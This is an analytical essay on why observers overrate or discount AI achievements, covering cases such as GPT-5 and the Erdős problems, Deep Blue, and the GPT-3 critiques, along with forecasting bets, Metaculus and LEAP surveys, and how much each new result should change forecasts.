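In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an executive at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site marked a problem as open when he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers, some of them decades old, that solved the problems. Weil deleted the post, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing.

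The search was useful. Mathematical papers often describe the same question in different words, so an ordinary search can miss a solution, and Bloom himself had missed these. If OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 could find forgotten solutions, mathematicians would have had good reason to try it. Instead, people first heard that GPT-5 had done original mathematics and then that it hadn't, and many remember only the correction.

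This was probably the easiest overrated result to check, because one message to Bloom would have been enough. The episode showed that GPT-5 hadn't solved those ten problems, but it was very weak evidence about what later models would do, so the people who laughed could also draw the wrong conclusion. Within a year, OpenAI was publishing proofs for hundreds of open problems.

### Progress on paper: 81 studies of pruning

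Researchers sometimes overstate progress, as executives and press offices do. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) examined 81 research papers on making neural networks smaller. *Pruning* usually means training a network, scoring each of its connections, removing those with the lowest scores and training the network further to recover the lost accuracy. Many of the papers claimed that their method was the best so far.

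Blalock and colleagues tried to find out which method was best, but couldn't. More than a quarter of the papers didn't compare their method with any earlier one, and another quarter compared it with only one. The papers used 49 datasets and 132 network designs, in 195 combinations, and the most popular combination appeared in just 22 papers. Even papers with similar tests usually didn't report how much their results varied by chance.

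Leaving failed attempts unpublished can create the appearance of progress where there is none. Suppose 20 teams each test a new method, none of the methods is better than the old one, and chance gives each measured score a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. On average, the best of the 20 will look about 0.9 points better than the old method. If only that team publishes, readers will see a new record.

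Researchers also rediscovered old ideas. For example, a well-known 2015 paper reintroduced a 1989 method that removes the connections with the smallest weights from a neural network. Later methods did not consistently beat earlier ones in the published results.

Some coverage overstated this finding. Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Eye-Catching Advances in Some AI Fields Are Not Real* reposted a news story that reported no clear evidence of improvement over ten years. But Blalock and colleagues found that pruning itself can shrink a network substantially with little or no loss of accuracy. The missing comparisons make it impossible to measure progress over that decade, but there may still have been some.

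Evidence from some other subfields is more damaging because researchers there ran the comparisons. According to the Journal of Petroleum Technology, a 2019 study reproduced seven neural networks that recommend things such as films, and found that six did no better than well-tuned versions of much simpler, older methods. Another researcher compared a dozen image retrieval techniques on equal terms and found that accuracy hadn't improved since 2006.

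### Chess and the AI effect

People who discount AI often do so after a machine succeeds, a pattern called the AI effect. A short version, usually attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, is that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. The historian Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think* that every time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, there was "a chorus of critics to say, 'that's not thinking'". The roboticist Rodney Brooks told *Wired* in 2002 that each time researchers work out a piece of intelligence, "it stops being magical; we say, 'Oh, that's just a computation.'"

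Chess is the standard example. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual activity. Douglas Hofstadter predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that any program that could beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might get bored of the game. After Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in 1996, he told *The New York Times*, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't."

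Hofstadter had made a definite prediction and admitted that it was wrong, even if you could call this the AI effect. He added that Kasparov could still be a deep thinker, just as birds flap their wings to fly although aeroplanes don't.

Winograd also told Vendelø that when he was a graduate student, people argued heatedly about whether a computer would need full logical understanding to recognise speech, since many phrases sound alike and can be told apart only by their meaning. By 2000, dictation programs were up to 90% accurate using statistics and no logical understanding. Winograd expected the same to happen with many other supposed proofs of deep AI, including chess.

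Deep Blue's critics judged its skill correctly. Where they went wrong was in writing off large-scale search along with the machine.

### The GPT-3 tests of 2020

In August 2020 Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis published a critique of the newly released GPT-3 in *MIT Technology Review*. OpenAI hadn't given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their tests, which gave GPT-3 the beginning of a story to continue. In one, you are very thirsty and absent-mindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice. GPT-3 wrote that you drink it and are now dead. In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 suggested cutting the door in half with a table saw.

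Marcus and Davis called GPT-3 "a fluent spouter of bullshit". They published all 157 of their examples, including the many the model got right, and said they had chosen them to look for weaknesses. Their reporting was more careful than most praise of GPT-3 at the time. Other people then got better answers to some of the same questions by rewording them or letting the model try several times, which suggested that some failures came from how the test was set up.

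In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried published examples of this kind on a later version of GPT-3, which got most of them right. He concluded that larger models would keep fixing such mistakes. Marcus replied that the examples had been public for two years, so OpenAI could have trained on them, and that models still failed on new examples of the same kind.

Both had a point. A company can easily fix a famous mistake without fixing its cause, so rerunning published examples can't show how much a model has improved. But models have improved beyond those examples, and today's can complete long programming projects, which require keeping track of far more information than the juice example did. Even strong models still occasionally fail very easy tasks, which is the kind of unreliability that Marcus and Davis described.

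The critique holds up well as a report on GPT-3's skill in 2020. It was a serious mistake to read it as a forecast of where language models were going, but the critique encouraged that reading by expressing doubt that more data and larger models would solve the problem. The gains from GPT-2 to GPT-3 were a reason to be more careful about such forecasts.

| Result | First verdict | What people learned later | What misled them |
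| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHRDLU | A computer understands English | It handled only a tiny world and a prepared dialogue | Apparent skill |
| Watson | It will transform medicine | Hospital work was a different kind of problem | Difficulty for people |
| GNoME | 380,000 promising new materials | Experts found little that was new, credible and useful | A count of possible future uses |
| GPT-5 and Erdős | It solved ten open problems | It found solutions people had already published | Assumed difficulty and skill |
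| Deep Blue | It is only brute force | Search remained important in later programs | Lack of humanlike skill |
| GPT-3 | It has no idea what it's talking about | Later models fixed many of the failures | Present skill, used to predict the future |

For each of the four overrated results, a person with the right knowledge could have found the problem quickly, by typing an unplanned question, describing a real patient, reading a sample of the crystals or asking Bloom. For the two discounted results, the best evidence available was a trend that could have ended at any time, because nobody in 2020 could run the models of 2026. Overrating is therefore easier to recognise when it happens than discounting, at least for claims about what a system has already done.

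### Experiments on how people react to AI

In experiments published in 2023, the Stanford psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested whether advances in AI change what people consider essential to being human. They first asked people which of 20 human attributes AI could share. People thought AI could share some, such as using language and computing, but was much less able to share others, such as having a sense of humour, holding beliefs or being moral. Other participants then read an article about either impressive advances in AI or an unrelated topic, such as trees, and rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the attributes that the first group thought AI was less able to share.

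This is good evidence for part of the AI effect. When machines seem to be catching up, people put more weight on whatever machines still lack. The computer scientist Michael Kearns suggested something similar in 2004, that people may want to preserve a special role for themselves. But the participants were rating human attributes, and someone can decide that humour is more important to being human and still be very impressed by a machine that proves theorems.

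*Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reports six experiments with 2,965 participants. The researchers assigned labels saying that images were made by a human or by AI, so they could compare ratings of the same image under different labels. People gave an image lower ratings for skill, monetary value and other qualities when the label said AI. They did so even when they said they couldn't tell the two kinds of art apart, and even when they believed a human had worked with the AI.

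The effect on skill is hard to defend if the picture is identical, though a label does tell people something about how the picture was made. A machine can produce a detailed drawing in seconds, so the detail is less impressive than it would be from someone who spent a month on it. The effect on price is easier to defend, because collectors pay more for an original painting than for a perfect copy, and few people would call them irrational.

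The direction of the bias also depends on the comparison, and people may sometimes favor human work without marking down AI work. Yunhao Zhang and Renée Gosline (2023) studied advertising and campaign texts in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*. When people knew who had written each text, they rated the human work higher but didn't rate the AI work lower. None of these experiments asked experts to judge a research result, so they don't show how mathematicians or programmers would react to one.

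### When it is fair to move the goalposts

Critics of AI should sometimes replace a test as soon as a machine passes it, although supporters of AI often accuse them of "moving the goalposts" when they do. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote about a program that took standard IQ tests. It was a student project of about 960 lines, plus a list of 25,143 words, and it recognised a few common types of question, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. It scored above 100, the human average, on some of the tests, but nobody should conclude from this that it was smarter than half of humanity.

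A person with a high score usually has other abilities too, but this program had none. Its score was therefore a good reason to stop using those tests for machines, but not for people.

We can make this more precise. Let $A$ be the ability that a test is supposed to detect. When a system passes, the odds that it has this ability change as follows:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid A)}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not } A)}$$

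Suppose a system with general intelligence would pass a test 90% of the time, and we think a system without it would pass 1% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the system is generally intelligent by 90. If those odds began at 1 to 100, the probability is now about 47%. Then somebody shows us a simple program that passes, and we raise the 1% to 50%. A pass now multiplies the original odds by only 1.8, and the probability is below 2%.

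A critic who wants to revise a test should be able to explain why the second probability has gone up. With chess the explanation was search, and with *Jeopardy!* it was partly that nearly all the answers were titles in an encyclopedia. Contaminated test questions are another good explanation. "A computer did it, so it can't require intelligence" explains nothing, because it could be said of any task. Someone who argues like that has set the fraction to 1 for every possible test, so no result could change their mind.

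Critics who revise a test for good reasons may still need to admit that an earlier prediction was wrong. Someone who said that no computer would ever win at chess was wrong, even though chess turned out not to require general intelligence.

Marcus is a useful test case, because supporters of AI accuse him of moving the goalposts more than almost anyone. In 2022 he published a list of five things that he and Davis thought AI would still be unable to do in 2029, and offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet on them. A critic who publishes a list like that is not being evasive, however the predictions turn out. The list included working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, and converting any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem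 is strong evidence that AI can nearly do the last of these, even though it is a single proof.

Another problem with complaints about moved goalposts is that researchers never all agreed on what would count as artificial general intelligence (AGI). Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin wrote in 2007 that "general intelligence" was not fully well defined and meant different things to different researchers. Nils Nilsson had proposed a clearer standard in 2005, that machines should be able to do most of the tasks people are paid to do. Current AI hasn't met that standard, and people who still use it haven't moved the goalposts.

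Supporters can also change the standard for success by lowering it. The GNoME announcement counted a crystal predicted by computer to be stable as a new material, and Weil's post counted finding a published solution as solving an open problem.

### Which mistake is more common

The table lists four overrated results and two discounted ones, but that ratio means very little. People remember these cases because the first verdicts were wrong, so the table leaves out the results that observers judged correctly. It also leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed.

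Suppose observers overrate 100 results and discount another 100. Perhaps 20 of the overrated results become famous, because an overrated result usually comes with a checkable claim that somebody has a reason to refute publicly. Perhaps five of the discounted results become famous, because that happens only if someone persists with the result and succeeds. A historian would find four times as many overrated results as discounted ones, although the two mistakes were equally common. If popular writers preferred stories about stubborn inventors who were proved right, the same 200 mistakes could make discounted results seem more common.

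Overrating and discounting also go unnoticed for different reasons. If researchers abandon a good idea because nobody was impressed, no later success reveals the error, while a company that exaggerates a minor product may avoid a scandal because nobody buys it.

The same result can also be overrated at one time and discounted at another. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to classify simple patterns. In 1959 he called it the first machine "capable of having original ideas", according to an essay by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus in Informatica. That was a wild exaggeration. By 1970, they write, research of this kind had shrunk to a few isolated, underfunded efforts. Nearly all the systems in this report are now based on neural networks. The perceptron belongs in both halves of the table because it was overrated in 1959 and discounted in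 1970.

A better study would start with every result announced in some period, such as all the papers at one conference, and record what observers said about each before anyone knew what would follow. It would also record which criterion each observer used, because someone who calls a result useless today isn't wrong if it becomes useful in ten years. Other people would then judge the same results after two years and again after ten. The pruning study comes closest to this, since it covered a whole field instead of just its famous papers. But it examined what researchers claimed about their own work, which they have an obvious reason to judge generously, so it doesn't show how often other people underrated that work.

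## How these judgements enter forecasts and public expectations

Forecasters already do part of what such a study would require, because they write down what they expect before anyone knows the outcome. Their predictions also help us judge how far a new result should change our minds about what comes next, a question none of the four criteria settles. A result can be hard, useful and skilful and still barely change a good forecast, because the forecaster already expected it.

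### When a result should change a forecast

Suppose you give a 50% chance to the fast view, that AI will do most office work by 2035, and 50% to the slow view, that it won't. Then you hear about a new result. To update your odds on the fast view with Bayes' rule, the odds formula from the previous section, you multiply them by the probability of the result if the fast view is true, divided by its probability if the slow view is true. If the two probabilities are equal, your odds don't change, however astonishing the result is.

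| Possible result | Probability on the fast view | Probability on the slow view | Your belief in the fast view if it happens | If it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI wins gold at a famous mathematics contest | 95% | 85% | 53% | 25% |
| AI does a small shop's accounts for a month without a mistake | 40% | 10% | 80% | 40% |

The gold medal would be front-page news, but it changes your estimate by only three percentage points. The accounts change it by 30, though hardly anyone would write about them. If the AI had failed to win the medal, your estimate would have changed much more than it did when the AI won.

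In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. Both solved the same five of the six problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the result revealed little because of bad luck with the problems. On a difficulty scale devised by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, the five they solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the one they missed was rated 50. A Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 that May, and Google's specialised AlphaProof system had solved one rated 40 the year before. Anyone who knew this would have expected the models to solve the five and probably fail the sixth, whether they thought AI was improving quickly or slowly. A sixth problem rated 35 or 40 would have been a much better test.

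Epoch AI did learn something about the models' reliability, because the models could submit only one answer to each problem and wrote five complete proofs without a logical gap. They wrote the proofs in ordinary language, so they couldn't have a computer check them.

People who disagree about AI rarely give probabilities, but they can at least write down what each side expects. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, from around the start of 2025, describes a slow scenario and a fast one. Even in the slow scenario, models get more and more impressive scores on benchmarks such as FrontierMath, because those tasks are self-contained and have definite answers. A moderate rise on FrontierMath is therefore poor evidence for either scenario, although the essay counts clearly superhuman scores as a sign of the fast one. It recommends watching for progress on work without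 right and wrong answers, and for people trusting AI agents with longer and longer jobs.

The slow scenario also has AI speeding up AI research, but only by a factor of two. Both scenarios therefore allow for METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic in November 2026, dramatic as it sounds. An estimate of five would have been hard to reconcile with the slow scenario. However, the slow scenario also has AI finding tasks especially difficult if they take people more than a few hours, and the recent scores on freelance projects are evidence against that.

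#### Learning about the task instead of the machine

A surprising result can also mean that the task was easier than people thought. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that we mostly learned this about chess from Deep Blue. Its techniques hardly work for anything else, and few people had known that they were enough to play chess so well. He thought AlphaGo's success revealed more about AI because its methods were more general.

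He adds that we should expect many results like Deep Blue's. We don't know how much intelligence each task requires, and the first impressive tasks that machines manage will tend to be the ones we overestimated most. This is a good reason to ask about the skill behind a result before changing a forecast, even if you care only about the forecast.

#### Counting the same evidence twice

If one result doubles your odds on fast progress, ten independent results of the same strength multiply them by 1,024. But ten benchmark records from one new model are not independent. They may all come from the same improvement in training, so the right multiplier could be close to 2.

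*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence behind AI forecasts, found that repeated observations depended heavily on a few sources. Someone who reads five articles about rapid progress may therefore be reading about the same chart each time. The audit also found that testing methods had changed over time and that new versions of a benchmark didn't always keep the old scale.

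### Predictions made in advance

People easily decide after a result that they expected it all along. In the same essay, Yudkowsky describes a conference panel where famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered hesitantly.

One panellist said that a robot would not put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other chose Winograd schemas, which are questions about what a pronoun refers to. For example, in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", a program has to work out whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase. The best programs were getting 50% to 60% of these right, and the second panellist was confident that none would reach 80% to 90%.

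A new program reached about 70% within a few months. The prediction held for its two years, but by the end of 2019 language models were scoring around 90%. The dishwasher prediction is harder to judge, because it doesn't specify whose kitchen the robot is in, how many dishes it must handle or how much help it may have.

Yudkowsky took the silence as a sign that the panel's confidence about AGI didn't come from any real model of progress. He argued that anyone who can say what will be impossible in ten years should be able to list easier things that will be impossible in two. I think this is a little unfair, because a doctor can be confident that a patient won't live to 150 without being able to name an illness the patient won't have in two years. But the challenge does expose people who have never thought about what their view rules out, and anyone can try it on themselves.

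#### The Christiano–Yudkowsky bet

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed with Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI would improve. In November 2021 they looked for a disagreement that events would settle soon, and found one about the Olympiad. In early 2022, Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They were betting on whether an AI built before the contest would win gold under the usual time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Christiano also gave an AI less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem.

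They were betting for credit as forecasters and not for money. Christiano measured it in bits, where one bit means that the winner gave the outcome twice the probability that the loser did:

$$\log_2 \frac{0.16}{0.08} = 1 \qquad\qquad \log_2 \frac{0.92}{0.84} \approx 0.13$$

Yudkowsky would gain one bit if an AI won gold at the Olympiad, and Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit if none did. The difference is fair because both thought gold was unlikely, so a result without gold would hardly distinguish their views. One reader objected that doubling Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's over a single contest was far too much, and suggested an increase of 5% instead. Christiano agreed that a smaller change would be reasonable, since neither of them had thought very carefully about the contest.

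Christiano later posted detailed rules on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a page of the prediction market Manifold. The AI could write many candidate proofs but had to choose one, and partly correct answers would earn nothing. In an announcement quoted in Simon Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, OpenAI said its model had worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet. Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

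His other prediction held, as no AI solved problem 6 in 2025. In 2024 Google's systems had solved problem 6, which almost every human contestant failed, but they took up to three days on some answers. Christiano's rule for choosing the hardest problem also selected problem 3 that year, because problem 3 was about combinatorics and problem 6 was about algebra. Google's systems didn't solve problem 3.

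Christiano said beforehand how he would react to losing, which may be the most useful part of the bet. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a very sudden takeoff in AI's abilities from 30% to 50%. The change from 25% to 40% doubles the odds, so he must have thought that an AI gold was about twice as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2040 as in one where it doesn't. He would change his mind less if AI won gold in only some of the four years and never solved the hardest problem, which is what happened.

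He also listed questions the bet could not settle, including whether people should extrapolate trends and whether progress is smooth in fields with a lot of investment. When the result came in, a reader wrote that he had lost track of what the original disagreement was about. This is a common problem with such bets, because a question clear enough to bet on is often only loosely related to what the two sides disagree about.

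#### Scott Alexander's picture bet

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet one of his readers $100 that image generators would be able to put the right objects in the right places by June 2025. They agreed on five prompts, such as a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Alexander would win if some model got every detail right in at least one of ten attempts for three of the five prompts.

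Three months later he claimed victory based on pictures from Google's Imagen. The pictures showed robots where the prompts had asked for people, and many readers thought other details were wrong too, so he withdrew the claim. In 2025, ChatGPT's new image generator got the prompts right, shortly before the deadline.

Alexander was right about the direction of progress throughout. But he was the first to judge his own bet, and he saw success nearly three years before most of his readers did. An independent judge is more important for a bet on a picture than for a bet on a mathematics contest.

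Forecasters can also commit themselves without betting. In METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, eight experts and ten superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) predicted what would follow from several hypothetical test results. If one of those results later occurs, we can compare how they interpret it with what they said it would mean.

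### What makes a good milestone

*Toward Better AI Milestones*, an essay from GPT-4's time, lists four requirements for a milestone that is meant to show progress towards real-world effects:

- It should be clearly defined and easy to evaluate.
- It should indicate a real effect on the economy and society.
- It should test what we care about, instead of a proxy that is easier to test.
- It should have no degenerate solutions, which satisfy the wording but miss the point.

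The bar exam fails the third requirement. It works reasonably well for people because someone who can pass it can usually also remember what a client said last week, follow a long argument and avoid making up cases. The exam therefore doesn't test those abilities, and GPT-4 passed it without reliably having them. Exams also give the candidate everything they need to know about a problem, whereas a lawyer often has to find out what the problem is. Features that make a proxy easy to mark often also make it easier for a machine than the real job.

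A computer program called Racter is a good example of a degenerate solution. It "wrote" a book published in 1984, which could have counted as the first book by an AI. But the book was a collection of odd sentences about jackals and crows, and people were interested in it only because a computer had written it.

Testing AI on real work avoids many of these problems, but the work that remains gets harder as AI improves. Suppose we measure the percentage of open requests on a software project that AI can handle. People use AI to clear the easy requests, leaving the ones it can't do, so the percentage could stay near zero however good AI became. We could instead measure the share of completed requests that AI handled, which gives some indication of AI's combined effect but not of how good a particular new model is. The Remote Labor Index avoids the problem by testing every model on the same finished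 projects, though a fixed set can leak into training data.

The essay concludes that only two of its proposals, excelling at the Putnam (a university mathematics contest) and doing the laundry in an unfamiliar house, meet all the requirements. The Putnam seems a strange choice to me. It is clear and hard to cheat at, but no economy depends on it, and it is a proxy for mathematical research much as the bar exam is a proxy for legal practice.

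The requirements also conflict with what forecasters need. When Grace (2016) collected tasks for a survey of AI researchers, she wanted tasks fairly close to existing projects because these are easier to think about. Her list included winning Olympiad gold and routinely proving publishable theorems without help. Predictions about narrow tasks are better informed, but the tasks matter less, so it makes sense to ask about both narrow and broad tasks.

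### How well forecasters have done

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to predict events in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and other fields. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with the outcomes of the 38 questions that events have settled so far, out of 172. Four of these concerned AI test results:

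| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (contest mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Better language models raise all four scores together, so these results are closer to one large surprise than to four. If they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 500 by the experts' figures and about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. Even allowing for the connection between them, the results are bad for the superforecasters.

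It doesn't show that they are bad forecasters in general, because the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, such as the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly. Accuracy was also almost unrelated to how dangerous people thought AI or anything else would be by 2100, so neither side of that debate can use these scores to claim to be more trustworthy.

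Experts kept underestimating test scores after that. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

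A reader pointed out that there were only 15 problems, so a score of 14% is about two problems and 33% is five. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems, so the new model added only two that no AI had solved. A difference of three problems is an unreliable measure of how wrong the experts were, though they were still off by about five years.

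In *Wave 2* (2025), conducted in August and September 2025, LEAP had asked experts a more important question, whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help to solve one. They gave this a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040, according to Bazir's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof about a year later. If we spread the 20% evenly over the period, the experts gave roughly a 4% chance that this would happen so soon. One such miss could be bad luck, but it was in the same direction as the others.

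These misses all involve tasks with checkable answers. *Toward Better AI Milestones* notes that self-driving cars kept arriving later than people expected, while progress on chess and exams often beat expectations. I would therefore raise an expert's forecast of a mathematics score, but I wouldn't do the same for a forecast about nursing or road haulage.

### How a forecast can slip while scores rise

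Since January 2020, the forecasting site Metaculus has asked forecasters when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI. Their median answer has changed a lot, according to copies of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (around 2023).

| When people were asked | Median answer | Source |
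| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | The Decoder |
| Around 2022 | October 2042 | The Decoder |
| Around 2023 | January 2026 | The Decoder |
| February 2025 | October 2027 | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | Metaculus |
| 2026 | September 2027 | Metaculus |

Between 2023 and early 2025, the forecast date moved almost two years later, even though AI systems got much better at nearly every test. It has since moved in both directions. There are at least two good explanations for why the date moved later while the systems improved.

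The simpler reason a forecast date moves later is that time passed and the event didn't happen. Suppose forecasters think the event has a 30% chance of happening each year. The median date is then about 1.9 years away. A year passes without the event, but scores rise, so they increase the yearly chance to 40%. The median is now about 1.4 years away, which is five months later on the calendar than before, even though the forecasters have become more optimistic. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay made a similar point with a 20-sided die. If you roll until you get a 1, you always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds.

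The other explanation is that the rules require a single system to pass every test, including exploring all 24 rooms of the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Higher scores in mathematics or programming don't bring the date closer if the game is what is delaying it. A trader on another market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, bet against it, citing the game and the requirement for one unified system.

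In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick said that only the game remained, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited the other three tests to GPT-4.5, GPT-3 and GPT-4. Even if he is right about each, these are three different models, and the rule requires a single system to pass every test. There is little money in training a chatbot to play a game from 1984, so the date may partly reflect how long it takes someone to try.

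A forecast date can also move later because progress, though fast, was slower than people had hoped. All three explanations probably played a part, and we can't tell from the median date alone how much each one mattered.

### GPT-5 and the measured trend

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many people were disappointed. Some had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Others missed the warmer style of GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT and then brought back for paying customers within days. The software that chose which version of GPT-5 would answer also broke on the first day, so some users got worse answers than they should have.

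GPT-5's time horizon, as measured by METR, was roughly in line with the earlier trend. OpenAI's o3, released 16 weeks before, had a time horizon of 110 minutes. At the long-run rate of doubling every 207 days, that would have grown to about 160 minutes by GPT-5's release. GPT-5 reached 137 minutes, and the difference is well within the uncertainty of these measurements.

GPT-5 looked like a small step to people who compared it with o3, but could look like a very large one compared with GPT-4. OpenAI had released several models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so users saw the improvement in stages. If a company releases a model every three months, each one will look less impressive than a single release after two years, even if the technology advances just as far over the same two years.

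The complaints were still evidence about how useful and pleasant GPT-5 was, but they were weak evidence that progress had stopped, because even a model on the old trend would have disappointed anyone who expected one far above it.

### Whether GPT-6 Astra is general intelligence

When GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, people argued about whether OpenAI had built AGI. The answer depends mostly on how one defines AGI.

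LEAP's definition requires an AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Astra doesn't qualify, because even its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, didn't meet the standard for an employee at Epoch AI, and falling short in one such occupation is enough to rule a system out. Metaculus's definition of "weakly general" AI is much easier to meet. A system that can learn unfamiliar games as well as Astra does might well pass all four of the Metaculus tests if somebody tried. People who disagree about whether such a system is general AI could then each correctly cite the definition they prefer.

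ARC-AGI-3 was never likely to settle whether a system is AGI. The forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, about an earlier version of the test, uses the game of hangman to explain why. A model that can't play hangman is clearly far from AGI, but a later model isn't AGI just because it can. Suppose an AGI would pass a simple test 99% of the time and a lesser system half the time. By Bayes' rule, a failure divides the odds of AGI by 50, while a pass only roughly doubles them.

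The same score can still be important evidence about the speed of progress. Every leading model had scored below 1% in March, so a forecast that allowed for 62.7% on the standard harness by September deserves much more credit than one that didn't. You can update your forecast without deciding what to call Astra. Marcus's question about how well its abilities carry over to other problems matters more for that forecast than the name.

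### What the public expects

The public has changed its mind about AI less than experts have. In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where 7 is the technology of a decade, like credit cards, and 8 is the technology of a century, like electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the averages for people who answered both times:

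| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The public expects slower progress than experts and superforecasters do. Asked when AI will complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take an expert eight hours, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Fewer members of the public than experts expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years (42% compared with 57.5%).

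Survey results on that last question vary widely. In one survey that the Pew Research Center published in 2025, only 17% of American adults expected a positive effect. The gap between the surveys does not show that opinion improved by 25 points in a year, because the two organisations asked different groups of people and may have offered different answers to choose from.

It is also hard to show that any demonstration changed public opinion. Pew has regularly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, to 52% the following August. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could explain the rise, but in the same months well-known researchers signed public letters warning that AI might cause human extinction, and newspapers wrote about AI far more than before. The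 survey can't separate the effect of what people saw AI do from the effect of what they read about it. The share was still 50% in June 2025, after two more years of much better models.

Forecasting markets have the same problem. On the Manifold page *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, the probability of a gold in 2025 fell from 77% at the end of January to 43% in early April. In between, AI models had at first done badly on the American Olympiad, which may well have worried traders. But two readings two months apart can't prove that those results caused the drop, and traders could have been reacting to other events in February and March.

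Someone could just as easily make the mistake of blaming GPT-5's disappointing launch for a later Metaculus forecast. The forecast date for weakly general AI moved six months later between the end of August and the end of October 2025, but GPT-5 came out on 7 August, more than three weeks before the August reading, which gave the earliest date of any 2025 reading in the table.

Asking the same people twice, as LEAP does, rules out the possibility that the answers changed because different people responded. It doesn't show why people changed their minds. By the spring 2026 survey, the experts had seen nine months of new models and of news about investment, jobs and accidents.

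Random assignment can separate these causes. Santoro and Monin randomly assigned some people to read an article about advances in AI, so the article is the best explanation for the difference in what people then called essential to being human. A similar experiment could show some people a demonstration, show others the same demonstration along with its failure rate, and ask everyone what they expect AI to do in two years. Asking them again a month later would show whether the effect lasts.

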